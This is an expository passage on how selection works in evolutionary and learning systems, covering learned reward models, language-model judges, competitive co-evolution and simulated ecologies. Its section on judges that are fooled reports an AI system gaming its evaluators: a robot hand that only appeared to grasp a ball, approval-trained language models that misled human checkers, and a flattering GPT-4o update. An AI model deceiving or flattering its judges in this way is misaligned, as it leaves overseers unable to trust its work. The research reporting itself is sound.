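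Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, go further and add a term to the training score. The term improves a network's score when a second network can easily compress its internal activity. Networks trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more regular internal patterns. The extra term also helped a small network similar to a language model learn division in modular arithmetic, where counting starts again from 0 after 96. It typically reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with a standard method alone. The paper, co-written by Lehman and Stanley, suggests that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary for good internal organisation. If that holds for larger networks, a calculated score could provide one of the main benefits of human selection.

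### Making a judgement go further

Another answer to fatigue is to train a model to predict the judge. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues did this in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system showed a person two short clips of an agent and asked which was better. It then trained a neural network, the reward model, to give each clip a score that fitted the answers:

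P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the scores for the two clips, and e is about 2.718. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the scores to make B more likely. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the person never has to rate a clip out of ten.

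The reward model can then score millions of clips that nobody has watched. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. They used reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary algorithm could use the same kind of score.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the person has compared. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep asking for comparisons as the agent improved. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies were very long.

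### Language models as judges

A language model may already contain much of what a reward model has to learn, because its training text includes many human opinions about what is good, dull or absurd. OMNI-EPIC, the system that writes its own training environments, uses a language model to compare each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and reject it if the difference is not interesting. ASAL, which Akarsh Kumar and others introduced in 2024, uses a model trained on images and captions to search for artificial-life simulations that match a written description or that keep producing images unlike their earlier ones. A 2025 successor, ASAL++, adds a second model that proposes the next target based on what has evolved so far.

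These systems work without human judges, but their choices may not match a person's. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026) compared models with people more directly by rebuilding Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, in place of the users. The models chose parents, published and titled pictures, and rated one another's work. When the models could decide when to publish, they did so almost at once, so the experimenters made every session last 20 generations.

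The human collection seemed more evocative and more diverse to Earle and colleagues, and their family trees illustrate this impression. One human line went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. The ancestors of a similar car from the models were an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. People seemed to make bigger leaps and end up with sharper pictures.

The models' choices also produced only slightly more variety than random choice. The standard set-up scored 0.614 for variety in the pictures' appearance and 0.696 for variety in their meaning, compared with 0.612 and 0.692 for random choice. The models did somewhat better at producing pictures that resembled known objects, scoring 0.087 against 0.080 for random choice.

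Giving the models up to 1,000 different personalities raised the two measures of variety to 0.665 and 0.734. But Earle and colleagues report that adding more personalities also spread vague, noisy pictures through the collection, some of which may have been exploiting the models' weaknesses. The measures of variety come from AI models too, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a person would find the collection more interesting.

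Language models' judgements match people's better on narrower questions. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbot answers was better. Its choices matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. Do and colleagues used a vision-language model to decide whether an altered picture still showed a skull, which is much easier than noticing that a frog might lead to a car. Its answers broadly matched what the researchers saw.

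### Judges who are fooled or outmatched

Selection by a judge favours whatever the judge approves of, which may only look like the right behaviour. In one of the 2017 experiments with reward models, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball instead learned to move between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. A reward model cannot correct such a mistake, because it is trained on the same judgements.

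More capable systems can mislead people in subtler ways. In work they presented in 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the answers. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

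Using more judges does not solve this if they all share a weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

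More time would probably have helped Wen's judges, because they could understand the texts and programs. Extra time would not help a beginner decide which of two Go masters had played the better move. People can often judge work they could not produce, such as a novel, but they have to be able to understand it. Until a system passes human level, somebody should usually be able to understand its work. However, that person may be a rare expert who needs a week to check one answer, and selection needs many thousands of judgements.

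Sometimes the judge can avoid the problem by looking only at the result. A computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems, and a beginner who can't assess any of the moves in a game between two Go masters can still find out who won.

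## Experiments in competitive co-evolution

In competitive co-evolution, an agent's fitness is its average result over several games against opponents that are also evolving. The opponents come either from its own population or from a second one that plays the other side. Computing fitness only requires recording who won each game. Risi and Togelius (2014), in *Neuroevolution in Games*, compare the opponents' improvement to making a task harder in stages, except that the designer doesn't have to plan the stages.

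### How much a game can reveal

Selection learns most from games whose results are hard to predict. Information theory measures this in bits. If one side wins with probability p, the result of a game carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

| Chance that the stronger side wins | Information in one result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
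| 100% | 0 bits |

When one player has a 99% chance of winning, it takes about 12 games to get as much information as one game between equals can give. These amounts of information are upper limits on what we can learn about skill, because some of the information may be about luck. A fair coin toss, for example, gives a full bit of information but none about the skill of the person tossing it. But when everyone can predict the result, the game gives no new information about either player.

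Co-evolving opponents usually start out equally bad and can improve at a similar rate, so their games can stay informative for much longer than games against a fixed opponent.

Evenly matched opponents don't always solve the bootstrap problem. If two robots play capture the flag and neither can find the flag, every game is a draw. In *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, Nelson used a score that helped the earliest robots past this stage and relied less on the designer's ideas later. The resulting networks had about 5,000 connection strengths, far more than most evolved robot controllers of the time.

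### Sorting networks and their parasites

A sorting network is a fixed list of steps for putting numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. A network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. For 16 numbers, the shortest network people had found used 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

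In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve a short sorting network for 16 numbers. He used populations of about 65,000 networks and scored each one by how many sample sequences it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 comparisons. Hillis noticed that after a few generations nearly every network passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to separate better networks from worse ones. The populations also got stuck on fairly good networks that could improve only by first getting worse.

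He then let the tests evolve too, as a second population of parasites, each a set of 10 to 20 sequences. Networks and parasites lived on the same grid, and each network was tested on the parasite at its own location. The network scored by sorting the sequences, and the parasite scored when the network failed to sort them. If a flawed network became common, parasites that exposed the flaw multiplied, which gave an advantage to networks without the flaw. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the best known network.

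Hillis's result is unusually easy to check. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s will sort any numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a network for 16 numbers works. Anyone can also count the network's comparisons.

The networks had a head start because Hillis gave them all the same first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share. He also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but reported only the co-evolving version in detail, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from evolving the tests and how much from changing them at all.

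### Contests for a cube

Sorting has a correct answer, but many contests don't. In 1994, Karl Sims put pairs of his virtual creatures on either side of a cube and gave them eight seconds to get control of it. Their bodies and controllers evolved together. The score depended on how far each creature was from the cube at the end:

fitness = 1 + (opponent's distance − own distance) / (opponent's distance + own distance)

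A creature that finished 1 metre from the cube while its opponent was 3 metres away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. A creature could therefore raise its score by getting slightly closer, long before any creature could reach the cube, or by keeping its opponent away. Some covered the cube with their bodies, and others pushed their opponent aside.

Sims had to decide which creatures would compete against each other. With 300 creatures, matching each one against every other takes 44,850 contests per generation. Giving each creature one random opponent takes only 150, but a creature may score well just because its opponent was weak. Sims got the most interesting results by matching every creature against the best one from the previous generation, which takes 299 contests and gives them all the same test.

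He had no overall measure of success, so "interesting" was his own judgement. His contests are good evidence that a simple rule for winning can produce varied strategies, but much weaker evidence that the creatures kept getting better.

### Robot duels

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, measured the size of their networks and how well they played a game between two simulated robots. The robots started on opposite sides of a room containing nine pieces of food. Moving used energy and eating restored it. When the robots collided, the one with more energy won, and if there was no winner after 750 steps, neither scored. A good player had to collect food, chase, escape and switch between these behaviours at the right times.

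The networks evolved with NEAT and started without hidden neurons (those between the sensors and the motors). To track progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen kept a list of dominant strategies for each run. The list began with the first generation's champion. They added a later champion only if it beat every strategy already on the list, playing 288 games against each. After 500 generations, the lists had about 15 entries on average.

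Between the first and last entries, the average number of connections tripled and the average number of hidden neurons rose from zero to almost six. NEAT only adds structure, so the networks might have grown even if larger ones were no better at winning. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested this by repeating the experiment with winners chosen at random. Those populations contained both much smaller and much larger networks than the dominant ones. The dominant networks in the original experiment therefore grew because the extra structure helped them win.

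The robots' behaviour also became more complex. In one run, the early robots followed their opponents even when they had less energy than the opponent and were likely to lose a collision. By generation 200, they rested when they were low on energy and let the opponent tire itself out. By generation 267, they could still rest when they needed to, but a new neuron also allowed them to switch suddenly to an all-out attack. A robot from another run gave up the second-to-last piece of food, saved its energy, and got to the last piece before its opponent.

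Stanley and Miikkulainen then ran the same contest with networks that could not grow. They tested each run's best strategy against the lists from the growing networks, and recorded how far up each list it could win:

| Type of network | Average position reached on the lists |
|---|---|
| Growing | 91% |
| Fixed, 5 hidden neurons | 80% |
| Fixed, 10 hidden neurons | 40% |
| Fixed, same wiring as the best growing network | 82% |

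All the opponents on the lists came from growing networks, which may have slightly favoured other growing networks. But the large fixed networks did so badly that this bias is unlikely to be the main reason. Competition can keep producing harder opponents, but how far the agents improve also depends on what evolution can change about them.

### The Red Queen effect

Stanley and Miikkulainen needed their lists because ordinary scores can't show progress in a contest. If predators catch half of the prey in both generation 100 and generation 1,000, both sides may have improved greatly, or neither may have changed. If the catch rate then rises to 70%, the predators may have got better or the prey may have got worse.

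This is the Red Queen effect, which Leigh Van Valen named in 1973 after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, argue that it makes fitness curves misleading whenever the opponents are also changing. Comparing the number of dominant strategies across runs can mislead too. When Stanley and Miikkulainen started with large networks and let evolution remove connections, the lists of dominant strategies averaged 23 entries, but the resulting robots were much worse than those from the growing networks, whose lists were shorter.

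### Cycling and forgetting

Rock, paper, scissors shows how a population can keep changing without improving. Suppose every player always makes the same choice, a win scores 1 and a draw scores 0.5. Each choice's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share multiplied by its average score. If 60% of the players start with rock, the population changes like this:

| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score |
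|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34% | 59% | 7% | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1% | 32% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 15 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 0.5 |

Paper spreads because it beats rock, scissors spread because they beat paper, and then rock returns. At every stage, selection correctly favours the choice that does best against the current population. By generation 15, paper would probably have disappeared from a population of 10,000, and it could spread again only if a mutation produced it.

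Pursuit can follow a similar cycle. Suppose predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators reply with D, which beats C. If B beats D, the prey go back to B and the predators then go back to A. Simione and Nolfi write that cycles like this were the most common result of earlier experiments. Such cycles also occur in nature, for example among side-blotched lizards.

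Rock, paper, scissors has no choice that beats all the others, so no improvement to the algorithm could make the players better. A pursuit game, by contrast, may well have better strategies, but the population can miss them because a small change is enough to beat the current opponents.

Stanley and Miikkulainen illustrate this with a robot that avoids an attacker by turning left. When the attackers start to cover the left, a small mutation makes the robot turn right instead. It survives, but it can no longer turn left, so it fails when the attackers change again. A robot that added the right turn and kept the left one would cope with both. Selection does not preserve the left turn while no opponent tests it, so the skill can easily disappear.

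### One-sided and mediocre contests

Co-evolution can also stall when one population always beats the other. If every predator catches every prey, all the predators have the same score and so do all the prey. Selection then has nothing to act on, as in the bootstrap problem, and both populations drift at random. A slightly faster prey animal gains no advantage if the predators still catch it every time and the score counts only escapes. Risi and Togelius listed this problem and cycling among the reasons co-evolution had not led to open-ended evolution by 2014.

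Designers can reduce the risk by balancing the contest. Simione and Nolfi gave their predators a top wheel speed 15% below that of the prey, so that neither side would win all the time. In populations like Hillis's, designers can also give a parasite its highest score for beating a moderate share of the networks instead of all of them. Experiments with sorting networks suggest that this can help. The designer then has to decide how hard the parasites should be, which is part of the work that co-evolution was supposed to automate.

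Contests can also get stuck on a mediocre strategy. Imagine a fighting game in which a draw is worth half a point and nearly every player hides. A hider scores 0.5. A clumsy attacker wins 40% of its fights and loses the rest, so it scores 0.4 and leaves fewer descendants. A skilled attacker might win 90%, but clumsy attackers may have to evolve first. The population can keep hiding forever with an average score of 0.5, the same score that two equally matched populations would get during a rapid arms race. The robot duels made hiding less rewarding by giving no points when time ran out.

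### Testing against ancestors

To find out whether a population is improving, an experimenter has to test it against opponents other than its current ones. In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller tested agents against their opponents' ancestors, as Simione and Nolfi describe. If both sides have been improving steadily, current predators should do better against older prey than against current prey.

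The test easily detects the cycle in rock, paper, scissors. The population in generation 8, which is mostly scissors, would average 0.62 against generation 3, which is mostly paper, but only 0.43 against generation 0, which is mostly rock. Its score against its own generation is 0.5, and we couldn't detect the cycle from that score alone.

A population that beats its ancestors may have become good only at beating its own family of opponents. Simione and Nolfi therefore distinguish historical progress, against earlier opponents, from global progress, against opponents in general. Experimenters can estimate global progress by using opponents from later generations or from separate runs. Nelson tested his evolved robots against a fixed, hand-written controller in tournaments of 240 games, and they won a modest majority in a difficult maze. A hand-written opponent gives a clearer measure than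 other evolved robots do, but only if somebody can write a good one.

Fitness can also depend on how well an agent does against past opponents. In 1997, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed storing the best agent from each generation in a "hall of fame" and testing new agents against the collection. A robot that loses the ability to turn left will then lose to the old attackers that made turning left useful. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a version of this method in their duels, where eight of each robot's twelve opponents were past champions.

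Evolving against a hall of fame of past champions preserves old skills but doesn't necessarily produce better ones. Simione and Nolfi describe a 1998 experiment in which robot predators and prey evolved against every past champion. They became better at beating old opponents but were less effective than robots evolved without the hall of fame. As the collection grows, selection increasingly favours robots that are good at beating those particular opponents. Replacing the champions with new random opponents would avoid this, but random opponents never get stronger. When other researchers tried random opponents with players of the board game Othello, the results were much worse than with a carefully updated archive of good players.

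### Predators and prey over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi thought the main problem was changes that help against current opponents but do harm against others. Their algorithm filters these out by holding back some opponents for a later test. With 80 predators and 80 prey, it works as follows when the predators are evolving:

1. Sort the prey into groups according to which predators do well against them, and choose the best prey from each group, ten in all.
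2. Choose the best predator against each of those ten prey.
3. Evolve the ten predators against the ten prey for 100 generations.
4. Test the ten evolved predators and the original 80 against all 80 prey, giving more credit for doing well against strong prey.
5. Keep the best 80 of these 90 predators.

The algorithm periodically changes sides, so that the prey evolve while the predators stay the same. A predator that has improved only against its ten training opponents is likely to be eliminated in the last two steps.

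The simulated robots moved around a three-metre square arena for up to 100 seconds. The sooner a predator touched its prey, the higher the predator's score and the lower the prey's. Simione and Nolfi ran the experiment five times for 150,000 generations. They repeated it with a simpler filter, which chose the strongest opponents without making sure that they were different from one another, and with ordinary co-evolution, in which every agent always played every opponent:

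| Method | Last generation with clear historical progress (predators / prey) | Last generation with clear global progress (predators / prey) |
|---|---|---|
| Full filter | 130,000 / 140,000 | 80,000 / 120,000 |
| Simpler filter | 140,000 / 140,000 | 90,000 / 110,000 |
| Ordinary co-evolution | none | none |

With the full filter, the final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 but only 0.25 against current prey. The final prey scored about 0.9 against old predators and 0.75 against current ones. Robots from the full filter also did better against robots from the other two methods than against one another. Ordinary co-evolution produced no lasting progress, although it tested every agent against all 80 opponents in every generation. Playing more games did not make up for the lack of a better way to choose which changes to keep.

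Simione and Nolfi describe this as the first long-term global progress in such robots, but most of the clear improvement came early. Against the final prey, predators from generation 140,000 were significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. Five runs may be too few to detect small gains, so the predators may have kept improving slowly.

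The robots' behaviour became more complex as well. Simione and Nolfi measured this by how much a robot changed its speed and direction from one moment to the next. Complexity rose until about generation 90,000 with the full filter, and was closely correlated with performance, but it did not rise with ordinary co-evolution. The measure is crude, since a robot that moved at random would get a high score. But the most complex episodes also looked sophisticated, with predators suddenly reversing to block each new escape route. The networks were fixed at only ten internal neurons, which may be one reason progress slowed.

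### Evolving many different opponents

A population can also avoid relying on a single kind of opponent by preserving many kinds. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) tests GAME, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it finds for each of many kinds of behaviour, on three contests. GAME evolves one side against a fixed, varied set of opponents, selects a varied set of the winners, and then evolves the other side against those. In two of the contests, it compares behaviours by passing videos of the fights through a model trained on images and captions, so nobody has to list the differences that matter.

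In a battle game, each side controlled 160 soldiers with a shared set of rules that could grow as it evolved. In one of three runs, the share of red armies that targeted the weakest enemy archers rose from 0% to 40%, while the share of blue armies that healed their archers rose from 1% to 30%. This looks like an arms race, but it did not happen in the other two runs.

Anne and colleagues also measured the share of strategies in each generation that produced a new ranking of their opponents, which suggests that these strategies posed a new kind of challenge. The share fell from about 80% in the early generations to 60% by the twentieth. It fell almost to zero when the program kept only the best solution against each opponent, regardless of variety. When the program stopped carrying solutions over between generations, the share stayed at about 90% but the armies fought less well, so new challenges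 are not a reliable sign of better players.

Another version favoured smaller sets of rules whenever two armies fought equally well. It produced weaker armies in the end, probably because it removed parts that made no difference at first but would have been useful later. Lenski and colleagues had found many neutral steps of this kind in the evolution of EQU.

In the other two contests, Anne and colleagues compared GAME with a search that evolved only one side, against fixed opponents, with the same total number of trials. In a wrestling contest between soft robots, GAME's best robots were clearly stronger. The fixed opponents were random robots, many of them slow, and a robot that already beats a slow opponent gains little by becoming faster. In a card game, GAME's decks were significantly better in seven of ten comparisons, and the other three showed no significant difference. But the one-sided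 search found a wider variety of solutions in both contests.

Co-evolution did not make these contests open-ended. In the wrestling run that Anne and colleagues examined, every main type of body had appeared by the first generation, and later generations only improved them. Each robot had to fit into a five-by-five grid of blocks and could not respond to its opponent. Anne and colleagues blame limits like these for the lack of continuing novelty, and suggest trying GAME in settings where evolution has more room to build new things.

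### What the rule for winning leaves out

Sims, Hillis, and Stanley and Miikkulainen each decided what would count as success before evolution began, although people often describe co-evolution as evolution without an explicit objective. Sims wrote a formula for controlling the cube, Hillis defined correct sorting, and Stanley and Miikkulainen set the rule that the robot with more energy wins a collision. Stanley and Miikkulainen still write that their duels have "no explicit fitness function".

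Stanley and Miikkulainen judged robots by contests against other robots, not on an absolute scale of skill. They gave no marks for resting at the right time or saving energy for the last piece of food. An absolute scale would have been difficult to write because they didn't know which strategies would evolve. The contest's short rule could also be used to compare both beginners with beginners and experts with experts. Blondie24, a checkers program, reached expert level by evolving networks that played against one another.

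As with Go, a short rule for winning can reward skills the designer has not thought of, but only if those skills help an agent win. To evolve human-level intelligence through contests, a designer still has to find contests that an agent with only narrow skills cannot win.

Adding language to a contest does not guarantee this. Suppose two agents negotiate over how to divide ten coins, and each scores the number of coins it gets. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The agents might learn to explain, bluff and work out what the other side wants. But against an opponent that accepts any offer above zero, an agent can get nine coins by repeating "nine for me" and refusing everything else. If such opponents are common, selection will favour stubbornness, and the agents may never need to understand language.

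## Simulated worlds with no written fitness function

A designer who can't find the right contest could instead write no fitness function. In some simulations, agents share a world where they have to eat, survive and reproduce, and the program never ranks them. Channon and Damper think only this kind of natural selection can keep producing behaviour that nobody specified, and these worlds are the most direct test of that claim.

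### Selection by survival

Suppose a world has enough food for 1,000 agents, and each leaves one surviving offspring on average. A mutation then makes one agent slightly better at finding food, and agents of its type leave an average of 1.05, even though nobody wrote a rule that rewards finding food. Its line has only about a one in ten chance of lasting, because a single agent can easily die or fail to reproduce through bad luck. If the line lasts, the ratio of its type to the others grows by about 5% a generation, and it makes up half the population after roughly 140 generations.

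The bootstrap problem is harsher in these worlds because a useless first generation dies out, which ends the run. Most designers have therefore helped evolution at the start. Tierra began with a program that could already copy itself. PolyWorld sometimes needed a temporary fitness function until its agents could maintain their numbers by mating. In Geb, every organism starts with a network that makes it try to reproduce.

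### Tierra and PolyWorld

In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, short computer programs competed for space in a computer's memory. A program could not overwrite its neighbours, but it could read and run their code. Ray wrote the first program himself, and random errors altered the copies. When the memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs, but a program that caused errors was deleted sooner.

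Parasites soon evolved. They had lost almost half of the original code, including the copying code, and ran a neighbour's instead. This let them reproduce almost twice as fast, but they could not survive without hosts, so the two populations rose and fell in linked cycles. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved code that made a parasite copy the host instead of itself.

Channon and Damper worked through the code and found these results less dramatic than they seemed. Programs in Tierra locate one another's code by searching for matching labels of four bits. Changing one bit in one label turns Ray's original program into a parasite. Changing one bit in a different label produces a host that resists the parasite and exploits it. Random changes can easily produce the right four-bit label, since there are only 16, but more complex programs would need longer labels, and there are 65,536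 labels of 16 bits. Some programs also shrank to almost a quarter of the original length, mainly by losing instructions they did not need. By 2000, no one had reported new kinds of behaviour in Tierra for several years.

PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in the early 1990s, used neural networks instead of program code. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes agents that live on flat ground and see a row of pixels. They can move, turn, eat, mate, attack, change their brightness and adjust their field of view. All of this uses energy, which they replace by eating food or killing and eating one another. Yaeger reported that agents grazed, followed others, fled from attackers and fought back.

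PolyWorld's agents also learn during their lives, and Channon and Damper suspected that learning explained most of these results. The genes controlled only a rough plan of the network, so agents with random plans might have learned much the same behaviour. If so, the behaviour would stop improving once agents had learned as much as they could in one lifetime.

### Geb

Channon and Damper left learning out of their world, Geb, so that any new behaviour had to come from genetic evolution. They also left out food and energy. An organism's surroundings consist almost entirely of other organisms.

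Channon and Damper explain this choice in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*. If agents are to keep becoming more complex without a designer making their task harder, something else in the environment has to evolve too. They call other agents "the most obvious solution". This is a good reason to try social interaction, but it doesn't show that it is necessary. POET later made tasks harder for walkers that never met each other by changing the ground they had to cross.

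Geb is a grid, usually of 20 by 20 squares, whose opposite edges join, with room for one organism in each square. An organism has five possible actions:

- try to reproduce with the organism in front
- kill the organism in front
- turn anticlockwise
- turn clockwise
- move forwards

A child appears in the square beyond its parent's mate. If that square is occupied, the child replaces the mate. Organisms die only when another organism kills them or a newborn takes their place, never from hunger or old age.

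Each organism's neural network grows during its life. The network starts with three neurons, and the organism's genotype contains rules for adding more. Every neuron has a label made of bits. At each time step, the program finds the rule that best fits a neuron's label and replaces that neuron with up to two others, which have new labels and connections. The label also determines what a neuron does. For example, an output neuron whose label begins with 100 makes the organism kill, and one whose label begins with 101 turns it anticlockwise. Output neurons whose labels begin with 00 cause no action, but nearby organisms can still sense them.

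Genotypes started as a single bit and had to lengthen before they could hold any rules. For the next 10,000 to 20,000 time steps, very simple strategies dominated, such as going forwards and killing. Then, in every run, a species took over that constantly turned in one direction while trying to mate and kill. Each member's outputs helped keep its neighbours' networks active, so a group kept itself spinning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly or spin faster. The spinners also mated just before they killed, and the child usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of the killer's way.

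The killing left empty squares where other organisms could live for a while. Some of these organisms, which Channon and Damper call rebels, evolved to turn towards a spinner and hold that direction while trying to kill and mate. The rebel whose network they examined could sense the signals that spinners used to keep one another active. It sensed them mostly on its right and turned clockwise, so it responded best to enemies on the side it could turn to fastest.

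The rebels are good evidence for part of Channon and Damper's argument, because one evolved behaviour created an opportunity for another and no score described either of them. Afterwards, the numbers of organisms killing and reproducing kept shifting over hundreds of thousands of time steps, which suggests that more species evolved. But Channon and Damper could not work out what the later organisms were doing, even by watching them. They could say only that these organisms shared features with the earlier species but were different. Without a written score to show what the agents are getting better at, the experimenter has to recognise progress by eye, and Channon and Damper advised future designers to build worlds in which people can see what the agents are doing.

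### A beach with thousands of agents

At its usual size, Geb had room for only 400 organisms. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated populations of more than 60,000, in worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. Their agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. Every action uses some water and energy. An agent can reproduce alone once it has collected enough biomass for a child, which inherits its parent's network with small random changes. When an agent dies, its biomass stays where it fell. The agents have no memory and do not learn.

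Bejjani and colleagues varied what the agents could sense. Every agent could sense its own condition and the resources in its cell. Some also had a compass, and others had a compass and a view of the surrounding seven-by-seven patch.

The compass made the difference between survival and extinction in a world with sea on one side and a beach on the other. Agents that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some occasionally wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died there, so biomass gradually moved from the sea to the beach. In a typical run without compasses, the water eventually held too little biomass to live on, and the last agent died after about 185,000 time steps. In a similar run with compasses, some agents began to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. The miners had cleared the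 beach by step 200,000, and the population survived until the run ended at step 2 million.

They ran the experiment four times at each size, and counted mining whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak:

| World size (cells) | Starting agents | With compass: mined / died out | Without compass: mined / died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
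| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 4 |

Four runs are too few to measure small differences, so another 192 runs used worlds either 512 or 128 cells wide. Populations in the smaller worlds died out at about 25 times the rate of those in the larger ones, and mining appeared at about a sixth of the rate.

A large world might do better only because it tries more mutations. To test this, Bejjani and colleagues compared three sets of worlds with the same total area: 4 worlds 512 cells wide, 16 worlds 256 cells wide and 64 worlds 128 cells wide. With compasses, mining appeared in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out. One large world is therefore not equivalent to many small ones. The starting number of agents made no clear difference.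 In a world 256 cells wide, populations that began with between 128 and 8,192 agents soon reached a similar size, because the available resources set the limit.

Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a large population is less likely to fall to zero by chance. A successful mutant also takes longer to spread across a large world, so other types have more time to improve. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says more simply in John's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (2026) that a larger population is less likely to "get wiped out by something pathological early on". On the beach, for example, the agents' own deaths could remove their food supply before any had evolved a way to recover it.

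In an all-ocean world 512 cells wide, vision more than doubled the average population, from about 7,300 to 16,300. Agents that could see moved less and ate more. They attacked less often, but killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 0.38 for blind ones. In a world 128 cells wide, vision raised the average population only from about 850 to 1,090. Seeing further than the seven-by-seven patch brought no clear benefit, perhaps because an agent without memory can't make much use of a distant view.

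### Still insect-level

Mining, foraging and hunting by sight count as insect-level behaviours in this literature, although real insects such as honeybees do far more. A miner may need little more than a rule to walk one way until it has eaten and then walk back. Agents with compasses mined in all four runs on an island, where walking straight east or west always leads to water, but in only two of four runs around a lake, where no such simple rule works.

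The miners also did not clearly surpass agents evolved with a written fitness function. Floreano and Mondada's Khepera robot evolved much the same skill, returning to its charger just before its battery ran out, with a fitness function one line long. Natural selection produced the miners' round trip without anyone deciding what to reward, but the behaviour was no more complex. Walsman hopes that larger worlds will lead to something like an octopus or a bird, but he does not know whether this needs a huge world or a small, well-designed one.

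### The rules of the world

A designer who gives up the fitness function still has to write the rules for eating, dying and reproducing, and these can go wrong in much the same way as a fitness function. Kachler and Miras (2023), in *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, simulated 30 robots with no fitness function. A predator reproduced when it caught a prey robot. When a predator starved, the nearest prey reproduced if it was within a set distance.

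The predators evolved to hunt, but the prey did not evolve to escape. A third of new controllers were random and the rest came from parents, so if inheritance made no difference, about 66% of both successful predators and caught prey should have had inherited controllers. Among predators that caught something, the figure was 72.5%, which suggests that inheritance helped. Among prey that were caught, it was 65%, about what chance would produce. Kachler and Miras suspect that their rule for prey was too indirect, because a prey robot could be near a dying predator by luck. The rule also penalised prey that escaped well, since a robot that fled beyond the set distance could not reproduce.

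Bejjani and colleagues also had to get other settings right, since their populations died out when mutations were ten times smaller or larger than in the main experiments. Channon and Damper accept that the rules for growth and interaction in a world like Geb are analogous to an ordinary fitness function. The same spinning killers took over first in every run of Geb, so its rules probably favoured them strongly.

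A designer who relies on natural selection instead of a written fitness function has to build a world where the desired behaviour helps agents survive. This is fairly easy for foraging, because the designer can put food and water in different places. For human-level intelligence, the designer would need a world where abstract reasoning increases an agent's number of descendants more than speed, aggression or faster breeding does.

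### Measuring open-endedness

Evolution is open-ended if it goes on producing new and more complex forms with no fixed end point. A world full of changing agents can look open-ended when it is only drifting or repeating itself. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed evolutionary activity statistics to tell the difference. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Choose the components to track, such as genes or species.
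2. Give each component a counter that rises for as long as it persists.
3. Run a control in which births and deaths happen at the same rate, but chance decides which individuals reproduce and die.
4. Use the control to find how high a counter can get by luck, and ignore components below that level.
5. Check whether new components keep passing that level, and whether total activity keeps growing.

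If no gene in the control lasts longer than 800 time steps, a gene that lasts 5,000 steps in the real run has probably helped its carriers. Evolution is still finding useful changes as long as new genes keep passing the 800-step mark, and it has stalled if they stop.

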